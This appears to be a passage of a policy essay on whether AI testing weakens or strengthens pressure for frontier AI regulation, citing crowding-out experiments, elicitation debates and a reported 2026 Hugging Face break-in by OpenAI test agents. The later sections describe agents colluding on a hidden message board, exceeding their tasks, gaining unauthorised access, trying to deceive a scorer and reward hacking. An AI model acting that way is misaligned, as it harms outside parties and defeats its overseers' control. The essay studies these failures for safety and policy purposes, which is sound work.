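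A lack of legislation could also have encouraged evaluation, since a government that can't or won't legislate can still set up a testing institute. American states have little reason to set up a national one, and McNerney justified California's law by pointing to the federal government's failure to act.

Within the United States, however, testing and legislation both grew between 2024 and 2026. No state had a frontier AI law when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Two years later, three states did, one of which required audits, and Congress had a bipartisan bill that also included audits. Evaluation did not prevent this legislation, though it may have slowed it.

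Evaluation cannot be credited either, since AI agents had broken into outside organisations and voters were angry. In a November 2026 NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Data centres are also a local issue about land and electricity, so even this poll is weak evidence of support for rules on frontier models. The incoming Democratic Congress will also share power with a Republican president, and the law firm Crowell & Moring expected this to make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

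The six governments differ in too many ways to separate the effect of testing from those of lobbying, elections and trade. Individual decisions are more informative. Sunak and Newsom both cited the need for evaluation when they declined to regulate. This is evidence that the need for evaluation can serve as a reason to wait, but neither case shows that it changed the outcome.

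## What experiments in other fields show about weak measures and support for strong ones

No one can observe whether SB 1047 would have been vetoed if California had had no AI evaluators, so the political record has no control group. Experiments can include one. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, tell one group about a mild measure, and ask everyone whether they support a strict one. If the people who heard about the mild measure support the strict one less, researchers call this crowding out.

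Most of these experiments concern the environment. There seems to be no published experiment on whether hearing about company testing, outside audits or voluntary commitments changes people's support for AI regulation. The environmental results are therefore the closest available evidence on whether weak measures reduce support for strong ones, and their value depends on how similar environmental policy is to AI policy.

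### A green nudge and a carbon tax

In 2019 three behavioural scientists in the United States published six experiments with more than 4,000 participants in total. The mild measure was a nudge, which steers people's choices without restricting them. Electricity companies would enrol customers in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The strict measure was a carbon tax of $40 a ton.

In the early experiments, participants imagined they were policymakers. Some could only adopt the tax or do nothing, while others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In later experiments, all participants answered questions about both policies, but in different orders.

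| Experiment | Participants compared | Support for the tax alone or asked about first | Support for the tax with the nudge available or asked about first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat of the first test | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Same, with the tax's costs stressed | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Costs stressed, green nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Costs stressed, retirement savings nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% |
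| Order varied, general sample | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Order varied, public policy graduates | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Order varied again | 379 | 70% | 60% |

Support fell in every comparison that involved the green nudge, though three of the falls (72% to 63%, 46% to 38% and 70% to 60%) were not statistically significant at the 5% level. Pooling the environmental experiments, the researchers estimated a modest effect of 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.37).

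Adding a retirement nudge, which was aimed at a different problem, did not reduce support for the tax. This rules out the explanation that people simply disliked adopting two policies at once, because any second policy should then have reduced support. The effect also ran in only one direction. Support for the nudge aimed at the same problem as the tax stayed at around 86% in the general sample when people were asked about the tax first.

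The researchers found much the same with pensions. In the general sample, support for expanding Social Security was 41% among participants who first considered enrolling workers in a savings plan by default, and 59% among those who considered the expansion first.

Participants tended to think the nudge would work about as well as the tax and be much less painful, although the tax would cut emissions far more. The researchers suspected wishful thinking, since people who want a problem solved but don't want to pay for it have a reason to overrate a cheap solution. But even participants who knew the tax was more effective became less willing to adopt it once they could have the nudge, so mistaken beliefs can't fully explain the drop in support.

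The last experiment tried to remove the effect. Before asking about the tax, the researchers told one group how little the nudge would achieve and that most emissions came from other sources. Support for the tax was 72% in this group, compared with 60% among people who considered the nudge first without that information. Telling another group that the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes raised support to 73%. Neither message significantly changed support for the nudge.

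This is encouraging for evaluators, who can easily attach a similar warning to their work, as METR did in its introduction to responsible scaling policies. But participants in the experiment read the correction moments before they decided, whereas a minister may hear about a test from a developer months later, without the warning.

Some crowding out can also be worth accepting, but only if the weak measure does enough good itself. In the first test, adding the nudge cut support for the tax by about 15 percentage points, while 77% of participants adopted the nudge. If these shares were the chances of each policy becoming law, and the benefits of the two policies added up, offering the nudge would have been worthwhile if it achieved at least a fifth of what the tax would achieve (0.15 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 0.2). The same calculation for the other experiments that offered both policies together in the early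 design gives break-even points from about a tenth to just under a quarter. Supporters and critics of responsible scaling policies disagreed about the same question, whether a weak measure does enough good to make up for reducing support for a stronger one.

### When companies regulate themselves

A default electricity plan is a government policy, whereas companies do or permit most AI testing voluntarily. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) studied a closer equivalent in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* They suspected that companies could use modest rules of their own to head off stricter rules from the state. They tested this in experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that demand environmental regulation.

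Modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect on activists is the most worrying for Alfour's side, because we might expect activists to distrust a company's promises. The officials' response also matters, since they are closer than ordinary voters to the people who write laws.

The effects were strongest when every company in an industry joined the programme. If AI works the same way, a promise by the whole industry should reduce demand for a law more than a policy adopted by Anthropic alone. The White House accord of September 2026 is closer to an industry-wide promise. But such a promise may also justify some drop in demand, since it removes the problem of careless competitors for as long as everyone keeps it.

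Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that voluntary action by companies can increase support for legislation rather than reduce it, though the effect depended on people's political orientation. Their two studies examined how announced changes to corporate practices, such as adopting sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs, affected support for laws requiring those practices. An announcement might lead people to conclude that the private sector was already handling the problem, or it might alert them to a problem that needed a law.

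The two papers asked about different laws, so their findings don't necessarily contradict each other. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require all companies to do what some already did. Malhotra and colleagues compared modest voluntary programmes with stricter rules, including, according to Dana and Nadler, a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drinks. If a company gives up some plastic packaging, people could plausibly become more willing to require the same of its rivals and less willing to ban such packaging altogether.

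For AI, this would mean that voluntary testing raises support for some laws and lowers it for others. When companies already let in outside evaluators, the public may more readily support a law that requires outside evaluation, like the yearly audit in Illinois. The same people may see less need for the ban on superintelligence that Alfour wants. Evaluators who say their work helps bring about regulation and campaigners who say it hinders regulation could both be right, because they have different regulation in mind. No experiment has tested this explanation on AI, and differences in the samples or wording could also account for the conflicting results.

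Companies, like voters, can respond to voluntary measures. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper in the *Review of Economic Studies*, models the interaction between government rules, companies' own rules and boycotts. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. So substitution could occur even if no voter felt falsely reassured, because the parties may delay while they wait to see what the others will do. The model does not estimate how long such delays would last in AI.

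A company's voluntary measures can also lead to tougher regulation. Dana and Nadler's survey of earlier research includes the idea that a company may exceed its legal duties to trigger tougher rules and so raise its rivals' costs. It also includes the possibility that regulators demand more from companies that have shown they can comply. Either could help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois audit law.

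### People who feel they have done their part

Other experiments study people's own behaviour. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan shut down most of its reactors, and a campaign called *setsuden* ("power saving") urged households to use less electricity. About four years later, the political scientist Seth Werfel surveyed 12,000 people in Japan, as Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions* reported.

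Half of the participants read about the campaign and ticked off the energy-saving steps they had taken. The others either read the description without a checklist or read nothing. Werfel then asked everyone whether they supported a higher tax on carbon emissions. People who had completed the checklist were about 13 percent less likely to support it. They were also more likely to think that individual actions mattered more than the government's, and they ranked energy and the environment lower among national priorities.

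The magazine does not say whether the 13 percent is a relative change or a change in percentage points. If half of the comparison group had supported the tax, support in the checklist group would be 43.5% under the first reading and 37% under the second. That difference matters to anyone applying the figure elsewhere.

In additional surveys, people who had done one easy thing, such as recycling an item in the past week, were also less inclined to support the tax, though not by a statistically significant amount. Among people who thought recycling was important, support reportedly fell by 15 percent. Susan Clayton, a conservation psychologist who was not involved in the work, suggested that people may feel they have already done their share.

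*Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) tested in New Zealand whether thinking about cheap ways to cut emissions reduced support for national climate policy. The 1,846 participants owned lifestyle blocks, which are small rural properties. Some first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste, and all were asked about policies including higher petrol and diesel prices. According to Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, the information reduced support for climate policy and was less likely to reduce support for policies to protect biodiversity. As in the carbon tax experiments, the effect was stronger when the mild and strict measures addressed the same problem.

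Other researchers have found little or no harm. *Moderating spillover* concluded that reflecting on one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only under particular conditions, one of which was that the researchers described the policy's costs as falling on individuals rather than industry. Scientific American noted that some people who save energy go on to recycle more or drive less.

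Whether a weak measure raises or lowers support for stronger ones may depend on how people understand it. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, advises campaigners to present individual actions as steps towards a larger goal, such as limiting climate change. An evaluator could similarly describe a test as one part of a system that still needs legal duties and a regulator. This framing can't help if people never learn what the other parts are.

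Werfel's results apply better to the people who fund and carry out AI evaluations than to the public. A donor to METR, or an engineer who has spent two years building tests at UK AISI, might feel that she has done her share, while an ordinary voter who has never tested a model has no reason to. If so, evaluation could weaken support for regulation among the few people who are most worried about AI, and surveys of the general public would not show this. The opposite is also plausible, because people who work on a danger every day may become more convinced that it should be regulated.

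### How far the results carry over to AI

The environmental experiments show that a weak measure can reduce support for a strong one, but doesn't always. AI differs from the environmental cases in several ways that make it hard to predict the size, or even the direction, of the effect.

Unlike a nudge, a test produces information. People who hear about a default electricity plan learn that somebody is dealing with the problem. People who hear about an AI evaluation may learn the same, but they may also learn that the model attacked targets it was told to leave alone. The average effect therefore depends on which results people hear about. Suppose a clean result lowers support for a strict law by 8 percentage points and an alarming one raises it by 12. Testing would then reduce support if fewer than 40% of the results people heard about were alarming, and increase it if more than 40% were.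 Alarming results get more news coverage, so they may make up a much larger share of what the public hears about than of what evaluators find. A minister's adviser who reads every report would see more of the clean results.

The costs of the strict measure also fall on different people. Participants in the carbon tax experiments could expect to pay more for heating and transport. Most AI laws would place their direct costs on a few large companies, and the results of *Moderating spillover* suggest that crowding out is less likely in such cases. But a long halt to AI development could deprive ordinary people of useful products and reduce the value of their pensions, so they may welcome a cheaper alternative, much as people did with the carbon tax. This is another reason to expect testing to reduce support for a ban more than support for a duty to run audits.

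Legislators may also respond differently from survey participants. The carbon tax researchers tried to address this by contacting 4,455 graduates of a public policy school, of whom 641 completed the survey. Just over half of these had held a job that involved public policy. Support for the tax fell in this group too, and Malhotra and colleagues found similar effects among government officials, so expertise doesn't seem to protect people from crowding out. But these participants made hypothetical choices by themselves, whereas a legislator also has to consider party leaders, lobbyists and the next election. Those pressures could easily outweigh an effect of 10 or 15 points on her private opinion.

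Even a large fall in support may leave a law's prospects unchanged. In the first carbon tax experiment, a majority still favoured the tax after the nudge became available. But in the general sample with the order varied, support fell from 61% to 43%, which would have changed the result of a vote. A fall matters most when support is close to the level a law needs, and with SB 1047 a single governor made the final decision.

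Another difficulty is that the carbon tax experiments took participants a few minutes, and the researchers measured opinion immediately after introducing the nudge. AI evaluation has been in the news for years, alongside incidents, campaigns and warnings from the companies themselves. An effect in a five-minute survey might fade by the next day, or it might grow as people repeatedly hear that independent experts are checking the models.

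### An experiment on AI itself

A direct test would not be difficult to run. Researchers could recruit a representative sample, divide it into five groups at random, and give each group a short text:

- nothing about testing, only a description of a new AI model;
- the same description, with the information that the company and outside evaluators test its models, but no results;
- a report that evaluators tested the model and found no dangerous capability;
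- the same clean report, with a warning that tests can miss abilities and that no law obliges the company to act on them;
- a report that the model took dangerous actions in a test.

Everyone would then answer questions about two laws, in random order. One would require outside testing of every frontier model. The other would bar companies from training more powerful models until they could show the models would be safe. Asking about both would test whether voluntary testing raises support for the first law while lowering support for the second, as the environmental studies suggest it might. The second group is needed to separate the effect of knowing that tests exist from the effect of their results. Comparing the third and fourth groups would show whether a warning is enough to prevent crowding out.

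The experiment would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d* between two groups at the usual 5% level, when about half of the people support a law, each group needs roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ *d*².

Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points (*d* = 0.10) requires about 390 people per group, or just under 2,000 across all five. Detecting a difference of 5 points requires about 1,570 per group, or more than 7,800 in total. Both sample sizes are feasible with an online panel.

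Legislators are much harder to study because there are so few of them. If researchers split 150 lawmakers, roughly as many as ControlAI has reached in Britain, into two groups of 75, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 23 points or more, which is larger than any in the carbon tax experiments. A finding of no significant difference would therefore be weak evidence that there was no effect. Legislative staff would be a better choice for a first study, because they are more numerous and their advice may influence how a member votes.

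People can also answer a survey without having to act on their views, so researchers could add a small test of behaviour, such as letting each participant send their representative a prepared letter in favour of either law. They could ask the same people again a month later, without repeating the text, to see whether any change in their views had lasted.

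## Whether testing speeds up AI progress or causes accidents

Evaluation could also do harm regardless of how voters or legislators respond to it. Testers have to learn how to bring out a model's abilities, and developers can use the same methods to build better products. Testing may also cause accidents, such as when a model asked to attack a simulated target attacks a real one. The evidence for such accidents is much stronger than the evidence that testing speeds up AI progress.

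### The elicitation dilemma

The 2025 LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, probably by Gabriel Alfour, argued that AI models have many abilities that nobody has yet discovered. When OpenAI released GPT-3, nobody knew about most of the abilities that people later found in it, and companies now move on to the next model before they have explored the current one. According to the post, red lines and evaluations work only if this reserve of undiscovered ability, or overhang, is small. If it is large, a model may already be far beyond a red line when a test first shows it getting there.

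Testers could look harder for hidden abilities, but one author thought doing so was itself research into making AI more capable, because a technique that gets more out of an old model will often work on a new one.

In the discussion of the post, one participant argued that this creates a dilemma for METR and for AI Village, a public project in which AI agents use computers to pursue open-ended goals. If their elicitation is weak, they miss abilities and give people unwarranted confidence, but if it is strong, they are doing "public competitive elicitation & amplification work", which helps others build more capable systems.

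The first half of the dilemma is serious only if weak elicitation misses a lot, and the second only if testers discover methods that developers would not soon have found themselves.

Another participant disputed both parts of the argument. The participant thought METR's elicitation mattered far less than the training OpenAI gave its own models, and cited 2025 scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. Claude Opus 4 scored 67% with a minimal setup and 74% with a better one, so the better setup removed only about a fifth of the failures. METR had also worked hard to improve agents on its own tasks and had beaten many commercial setups of the time, but the participant thought it had gained little compared with waiting six months for developers to train better models.

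If this is right, METR missed little and revealed little. But the SWE-bench figures may not hold for tasks that developers have not trained their models to do. In Project Naptime, better tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's score about fourteenfold. Another participant cited Anthropic's Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop badly. Anthropic thought it could fix many of the mistakes with more careful prompts and tools that were easier to use. The dilemma is worst for tasks like these, because testers may miss a lot if they elicit weakly but may discover something new if they elicit well.

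METR later checked whether its standard setups were holding models back. A critical post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, claimed that these setups were almost certainly worse than Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then compared them with the results from METR's own setups. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

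METR resampled its data many times to see how often each commercial tool came out ahead. Claude Code did so in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes), and the horizon barely changed.

The test was limited because METR's versions of the commercial tools were rough and its agents work alone, whereas people normally use these tools interactively. In Codex, for example, GPT-5 sometimes ended its work by offering further help, although no user was present. METR also doubted that a version of GPT-5 designed for Codex would more than double the horizon, but even a doubling would equal seven months of progress at the rate METR originally measured. Still, the comparison is good evidence that METR was not missing an obvious improvement in early 2026, at least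 on software tasks.

### Whether a middle course escapes the dilemma

A tester can work hard in private to elicit a model's capabilities, then publish the score and withhold the method. METR, then called ARC Evals, did something like this in August 2023. According to its *Managing risks of our own work*, it removed complete transcripts from a report on AI agents, along with detailed accounts of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. Its best guess was that publishing more would have reduced risk on balance, but it chose caution because some people who reviewed a draft had significant concerns.

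Withholding the material avoids most of the second half of the dilemma, though it prevents outsiders from checking what was withheld. But ARC Evals also planned to share some of it with AI companies, which are better able than almost anyone to use it to build a more capable model.

Another option is to elicit moderately and leave a margin for capabilities the test may have missed. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommended that developers set their thresholds with such a margin. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60% of the tasks in a test. If better elicitation could at most double a score, the developer should act at 30%. But if it could raise a score as much as Project Naptime did, the developer would have to act at about 4%. A model might reach that score long before it was dangerous, and on a small test, 4% would be hard to distinguish from zero.

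Choosing a margin therefore requires an estimate of how much the tester has missed, but Barnett and Thiergart concluded that evaluations cannot establish upper limits on a model's abilities. Developers could still base the margin on past gains from better elicitation and widen it for unfamiliar tasks. Combining private elicitation with a wide margin avoids the dilemma in which testers must either mislead the public or help developers, though some risk of both remains.

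### When testing methods spread

Auto-GPT is the clearest known case of an evaluation inspiring a more capable system. It was an early program that let GPT-4 pursue a goal by planning and carrying out a series of steps. Its author, Toran Bruce Richards, told ARC Evals that he had been inspired by a description of its evaluations in OpenAI's GPT-4 report.

ARC Evals thought a project like Auto-GPT would probably have appeared soon anyway, because LangChain, another tool for building AI agents, had come out independently before ARC Evals published its work. Auto-GPT was also not obviously a large advance, and one participant in another 2023 discussion said it did not work. The case shows that even a short description of a test can spread an idea, though this one may have brought the idea forward by only weeks.

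Paul Christiano defended sharing this kind of information in his 2023 essay *Thoughts on sharing information*. He had encouraged the creation of ARC Evals and wrote the essay at its request, though he spoke only for himself. He accepted that publishing what models can do might attract investment and inspire better research, but made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times larger than the harms from faster progress.

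He reasoned that officials and other outsiders would learn more from the information than the people who build models, who already have a good sense of their models' abilities. He also argued that developers may take too few precautions if they underestimate their own systems. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could reduce the risk from AI by tens of percent.

He also argued that some acceleration pays itself back. If people make the easy improvements to AI agents now, fewer will be left when investment grows, so progress will be slower later. Suppose that publishing a result brings progress forward by one day, and that later progress then slows by *c* days. If a day of preparation at that later time is worth *v* days today, publication gains time on balance when

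*c* × *v* > 1.

Christiano's central guess for *c* was 0.5. He thought a day of technical safety work would be about twice as valuable once AI was very powerful, which makes the gain and loss from publication about equal. For policy, he thought the later day would be worth more than twice as much, which favours publication. But he was sympathetic to estimates of *c* from 0 to 0.9. At *c* = 0.2, publication is favoured only if the later day is worth more than five days today, and at *c* = 0 none of the lost time is regained.

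One participant in the discussion thought the main question was whether people would have built the system anyway, and gave the example of ChaosGPT, a version of Auto-GPT that someone had instructed to destroy humanity. If people were about to build such an agent, it would be better for a tester to try a version first under controlled conditions. Building a more capable version than anyone would otherwise have made is much harder to defend. Testers can't know what others will build, but they can at least avoid publishing techniques well ahead of those in common use.

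Another participant agreed that sharing information was probably good but rejected Christiano's view that progress in AI agents would make AI safer. Christiano expected developers to build agents from steps people could understand, while the critic expected them to rely more on reinforcement learning in complicated environments, which would make the agents harder to check. Christiano had also thought agents might become about as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared, in which an AI earns a reward in ways its designers did not intend. This part of his case now looks weaker because reward hacking was a main cause of the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but his argument that officials need accurate information does not depend on that prediction.

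### Tests as training targets

A published test can also show developers what to improve. Companies quote SWE-bench scores when they release models, so they have a commercial reason to raise those scores. A participant in the 2025 discussion claimed that xAI had used about as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on the model's initial training, partly to do well on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle test, and on tasks like METR's. The participant gave no evidence of xAI's aims, and xAI would have had good reason to train a better agent even if neither test had existed.

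A higher score doesn't necessarily mean faster progress either. If a model memorises the published answers, the test becomes less accurate but the model gets no better at anything else. Testing speeds up progress only if training for the test also improves the model on other tasks, and the developer would not otherwise have done equally useful training.

Testers could check the first condition by keeping a comparable set of tasks private. Suppose a model's score rises by 30 percentage points on the published tasks and by 10 on the private ones. The 20-point difference probably reflects preparation for the published test. The 10-point rise is a better estimate of real improvement, but some or all of it might have happened without a published test.

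Keeping tasks private also helps when the subject is hazardous, because readers can learn something about making a weapon from a detailed question, and more from the answer. Testers can reduce this risk by publishing only the score and a harmless sample of the tasks. Outsiders then have to trust the tester's description of the hidden tasks, so a second tester with access is useful.

Developers have less reason to train for some dangerous abilities than for others. Few customers would pay for a model because it scored well on a biological weapons test, but people who defend computer networks value skill at finding software flaws, and a company can advertise it. Developers are therefore more likely to train models to score well on cyber tests, although customers would want the skill even if the tests didn't exist.

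Tests can also become targets for safety training. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI expanded its use of automated graders that reward a model for recognising an impossible task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If this works, testing will have improved the model's behaviour. But the training could also teach a model to behave well only in situations that resemble the test, so OpenAI needs different tests to check the result.

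### Results that attract investment

Sequoia Capital's *2026*, an essay for company founders, is direct evidence that investors use evaluation results to argue for building more AI. It cited METR's measurements and called the performance of agents on long tasks the "exponential curve to bet on". Assuming that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months, it predicted that by 2028 agents would reliably complete tasks that take a human expert a day, by 2034 tasks that take a year, and by 2037 tasks that take a century.

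The essay claims more than METR's result supports. The usual time horizon is the length of tasks that an agent completes half the time, which few customers would call reliable. Agents generally reach an 80% success rate on tasks of that length after the time horizon has doubled about twice more. METR's measurements also mostly concern software and AI research, while Sequoia's examples included recruitment, medicine and law.

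Christiano expected published results to inform outsiders more than the people building AI, and he was thinking mainly of policy. But investors are often outsiders too, so results that persuade a government to regulate AI can also persuade investors to put money into it.

But the essay does not show that METR's chart changed how much anyone invested. Sequoia Capital also relied on coding agents that already worked, which it could have noticed without METR. AI companies' revenue gave investors another reason to invest. To isolate the effect of evaluation, researchers would need something like internal investment memos from before and after a major result, showing whether the result changed the amount invested or was only cited to support a decision the firm had already made.

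Even a small effect on investment could affect many people, but it might not change AI progress much. If published results raised total investment by 1%, and this made progress 0.5% faster, developers would gain a little under two days of progress a year. Whether publishing the results did more harm than good would depend on what governments and developers did with the warning they provided.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

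According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the evaluation behind the July break-in to learn what its models could do and which safeguards they would need before release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent's task is to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer.

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test and meant them to work separately. About 1,200 of them found one another on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They found that agents divided up the work and assigned one another tasks, and that some risked failing their own tasks to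 gather information for the group.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. They later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

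Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later and announced this the next day. The company isolated the model mainly responsible, which it had never intended to release, and delayed some training. It now requires automated monitoring of sufficiently capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

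OpenAI could have reacted much sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these observations were, and the company resumed cyber evaluations after repairing the affected system.

### Whether the test caused the break-in

This break-in would almost certainly not have happened without the evaluation. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked. The agents could already produce the answers to their tasks, but believed the scorer would reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. Some came to believe this after reading the published description of the test. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents got their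 answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The tasks also gave the agents a reason to cheat. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake. Rewarding agents for reporting that a task was impossible would have given them less reason to continue.

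OpenAI had also left out safeguards that protect its public products. In a later experiment, adding the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning also did not cover the evaluation. The company estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

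However, much of the behaviour began before the evaluation. In May and June, agents in training had left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI found that during one training run, agents tried more often to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems, and that training then reinforced these attempts. The September incident in which an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot also happened during training. Stopping evaluations would not have prevented these incidents.

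The agents also responded differently to the same situation. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack's main phase quickly joined in. Others refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". Many that joined had also recognised that the activity was outside their task. The test created an opportunity and a motive, but an agent trained to stay within its instructions would not have joined in.

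The best explanation is that training made the agents inclined to cheat, while the evaluation gave them impossible tasks, a scorer to deceive and too little supervision. The break-in was therefore a side effect of evaluation under the counterfactual test. But fewer evaluations would not necessarily have led to fewer attacks overall. Suppose a bad action occurs in 1 in 1,000 test runs, and production safeguards reduce the rate to 1 in 100,000. A developer that runs 10,000 tests would expect 10 bad actions, while customers who run 10 million tasks would expect 100. The actual rate in ordinary use could be much lower, since few customers ask an agent to break into software, but the example shows that ordinary use can produce more bad actions than testing even when safeguards make them rarer per task.

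The evidence about training comes from OpenAI itself. The outside investigators looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July, and the earlier training incidents were outside their scope. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for deeper independent investigations, in which investigators could run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Developers could also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed, which would directly test how much of the behaviour came from training.

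In its first year, METR, then called ARC Evals, acknowledged in *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* that its experiments could do harm without appropriate supervision. It accepted risks only if they were small compared with those AI developers imposed and were matched by the benefits. In its 2023 experiments, a person approved every action an agent took while browsing the web. Nobody could do this for tens of thousands of agents, so large evaluations need automated monitoring and secure isolation from real systems.

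Alfour's proposal to stop funding outside evaluators would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI ran the test itself. The proposal would also have made an independent investigation by METR less likely. The accident is a much stronger argument for requiring developers to contain their own tests than for ending that funding.

### Accidents at other companies and at UK AISI

Other accidents in 2026 involved Anthropic, UK AISI, Meta and Google. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations.

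A misconfigured test can cause harm even if a model follows its instructions perfectly. If a tester tells a model to attack a simulated company, and a mistake connects the model to a real one, the model may have no way to detect the error. The tester's mistake is then the cause, and better alignment would not help. If the model detects that the target is real and continues, both the mistake and the model's behavior are to blame. Anthropic's cases may be of this second kind, since the company retreated from its claim that misconfiguration explained them.

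UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned internet actions by agents in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8% of runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would be about 5% to 14%. These figures do not measure damage, since an unsanctioned action can be anything from visiting a harmless website to attacking someone.

The Meta and Google cases both involved the testing firm Irregular, so unlike the Hugging Face case, they raise concerns about outside testing. A specialist can use what it learns from one customer's accident to protect the others, but a flaw in its standard setup could affect several developers at once. Public money for UK AISI or private investment in Irregular can pay for tests that create their own risks, and developers that hire an outside tester still need to check its containment.

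Such accidents also limit how far the benefits of testing can justify it. A company that discovers a dangerous ability because the model broke into somebody else's computers has harmed an outsider without that person's consent. The discovery may be as useful as one made in a well-isolated test, but the company can't fairly describe it as the result of a precaution.

### Inquiries and pressure for regulation

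The break-in at Hugging Face drew more attention to regulation. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and said that other companies' models would soon have similar abilities. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and possibly the last. In September, Senator Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the incident.

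The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, was also investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, so the disclosure can't have prompted it, although it may have given the agency more to investigate.

The accident also led to a call for legislation. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on LessWrong criticised the restrictive terms OpenAI had set for the outside investigators. The reader wanted a neutral investigator to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. If companies would not grant this voluntarily, the reader suggested a law requiring it after any incident above a set severity.

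These reactions fit Richard Ngo's expectation that early accidents would drive action better than test scores. They also count against the idea that evaluation always lowers the pressure for regulation, since a test that went badly wrong increased it. But they are a poor defence of careless testing. A similar accident in a commercial product would probably have attracted at least as much attention, and Hugging Face did not agree to serve as an example. Legislators could get much of the same information from compulsory incident reports and well-contained tests.
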